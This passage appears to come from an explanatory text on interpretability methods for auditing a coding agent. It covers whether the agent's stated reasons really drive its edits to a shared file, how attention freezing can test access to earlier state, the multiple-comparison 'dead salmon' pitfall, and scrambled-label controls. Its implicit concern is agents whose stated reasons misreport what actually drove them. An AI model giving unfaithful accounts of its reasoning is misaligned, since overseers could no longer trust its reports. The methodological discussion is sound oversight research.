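This problem could affect the audit's access test. The visible text still includes the shared file and the services that use it, so the agent might rebuild the missing state before it answers. The 88 reports could then be reconstructions, even if the agent's reports normally depend on the original state. The researchers could repeat the test with attention frozen to the pattern from the unedited run, which fits exactly because the text is the same. If the number of reports then fell to 40, but stayed at 90 in a matched control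 under the same freeze, that would be evidence of access.

Some differences between layers are expected, because removing the stated reason should have no effect at layers after the model has used it. But the researchers need to say in advance where they expect an effect, and publish the results for every layer they try.

### Choosing the site after seeing the result

A researcher who tries enough layers and positions will find an apparent effect somewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces this mistake with an untrained language model, whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations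 correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the researchers auditing the agent test 40 sites where the stated reason has no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 40. The 32-point excess for the stated reason is more than five times its standard error, so it would pass easily. But if the researchers had chosen the site because it gave the largest effect, 32 points would probably still be an overestimate.

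Statistical correction doesn't catch errors from a dormant pathway or an out-of-range edit, because those errors can produce the same large effect every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the full analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism in question. A coding agent with random weights couldn't edit files at all, so the researchers could instead scramble the labels that mark which projects have other services and repeat the entire search, including the choice of site. If the best site in the scrambled search also gives about 41 edits to the shared file, the original result isn't evidence for the mechanism.

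Eftekharizadeh's procedure prevents much of this. Researchers build the method on development data and use a separate set to settle the site and other choices. They leave the test data unused until everything is settled, then analyse them once. In the audit, the researchers would choose the layer, position, dose and wording of the question using other projects before testing this run. If the test failed, they would report the failure instead of trying another site on the same run.
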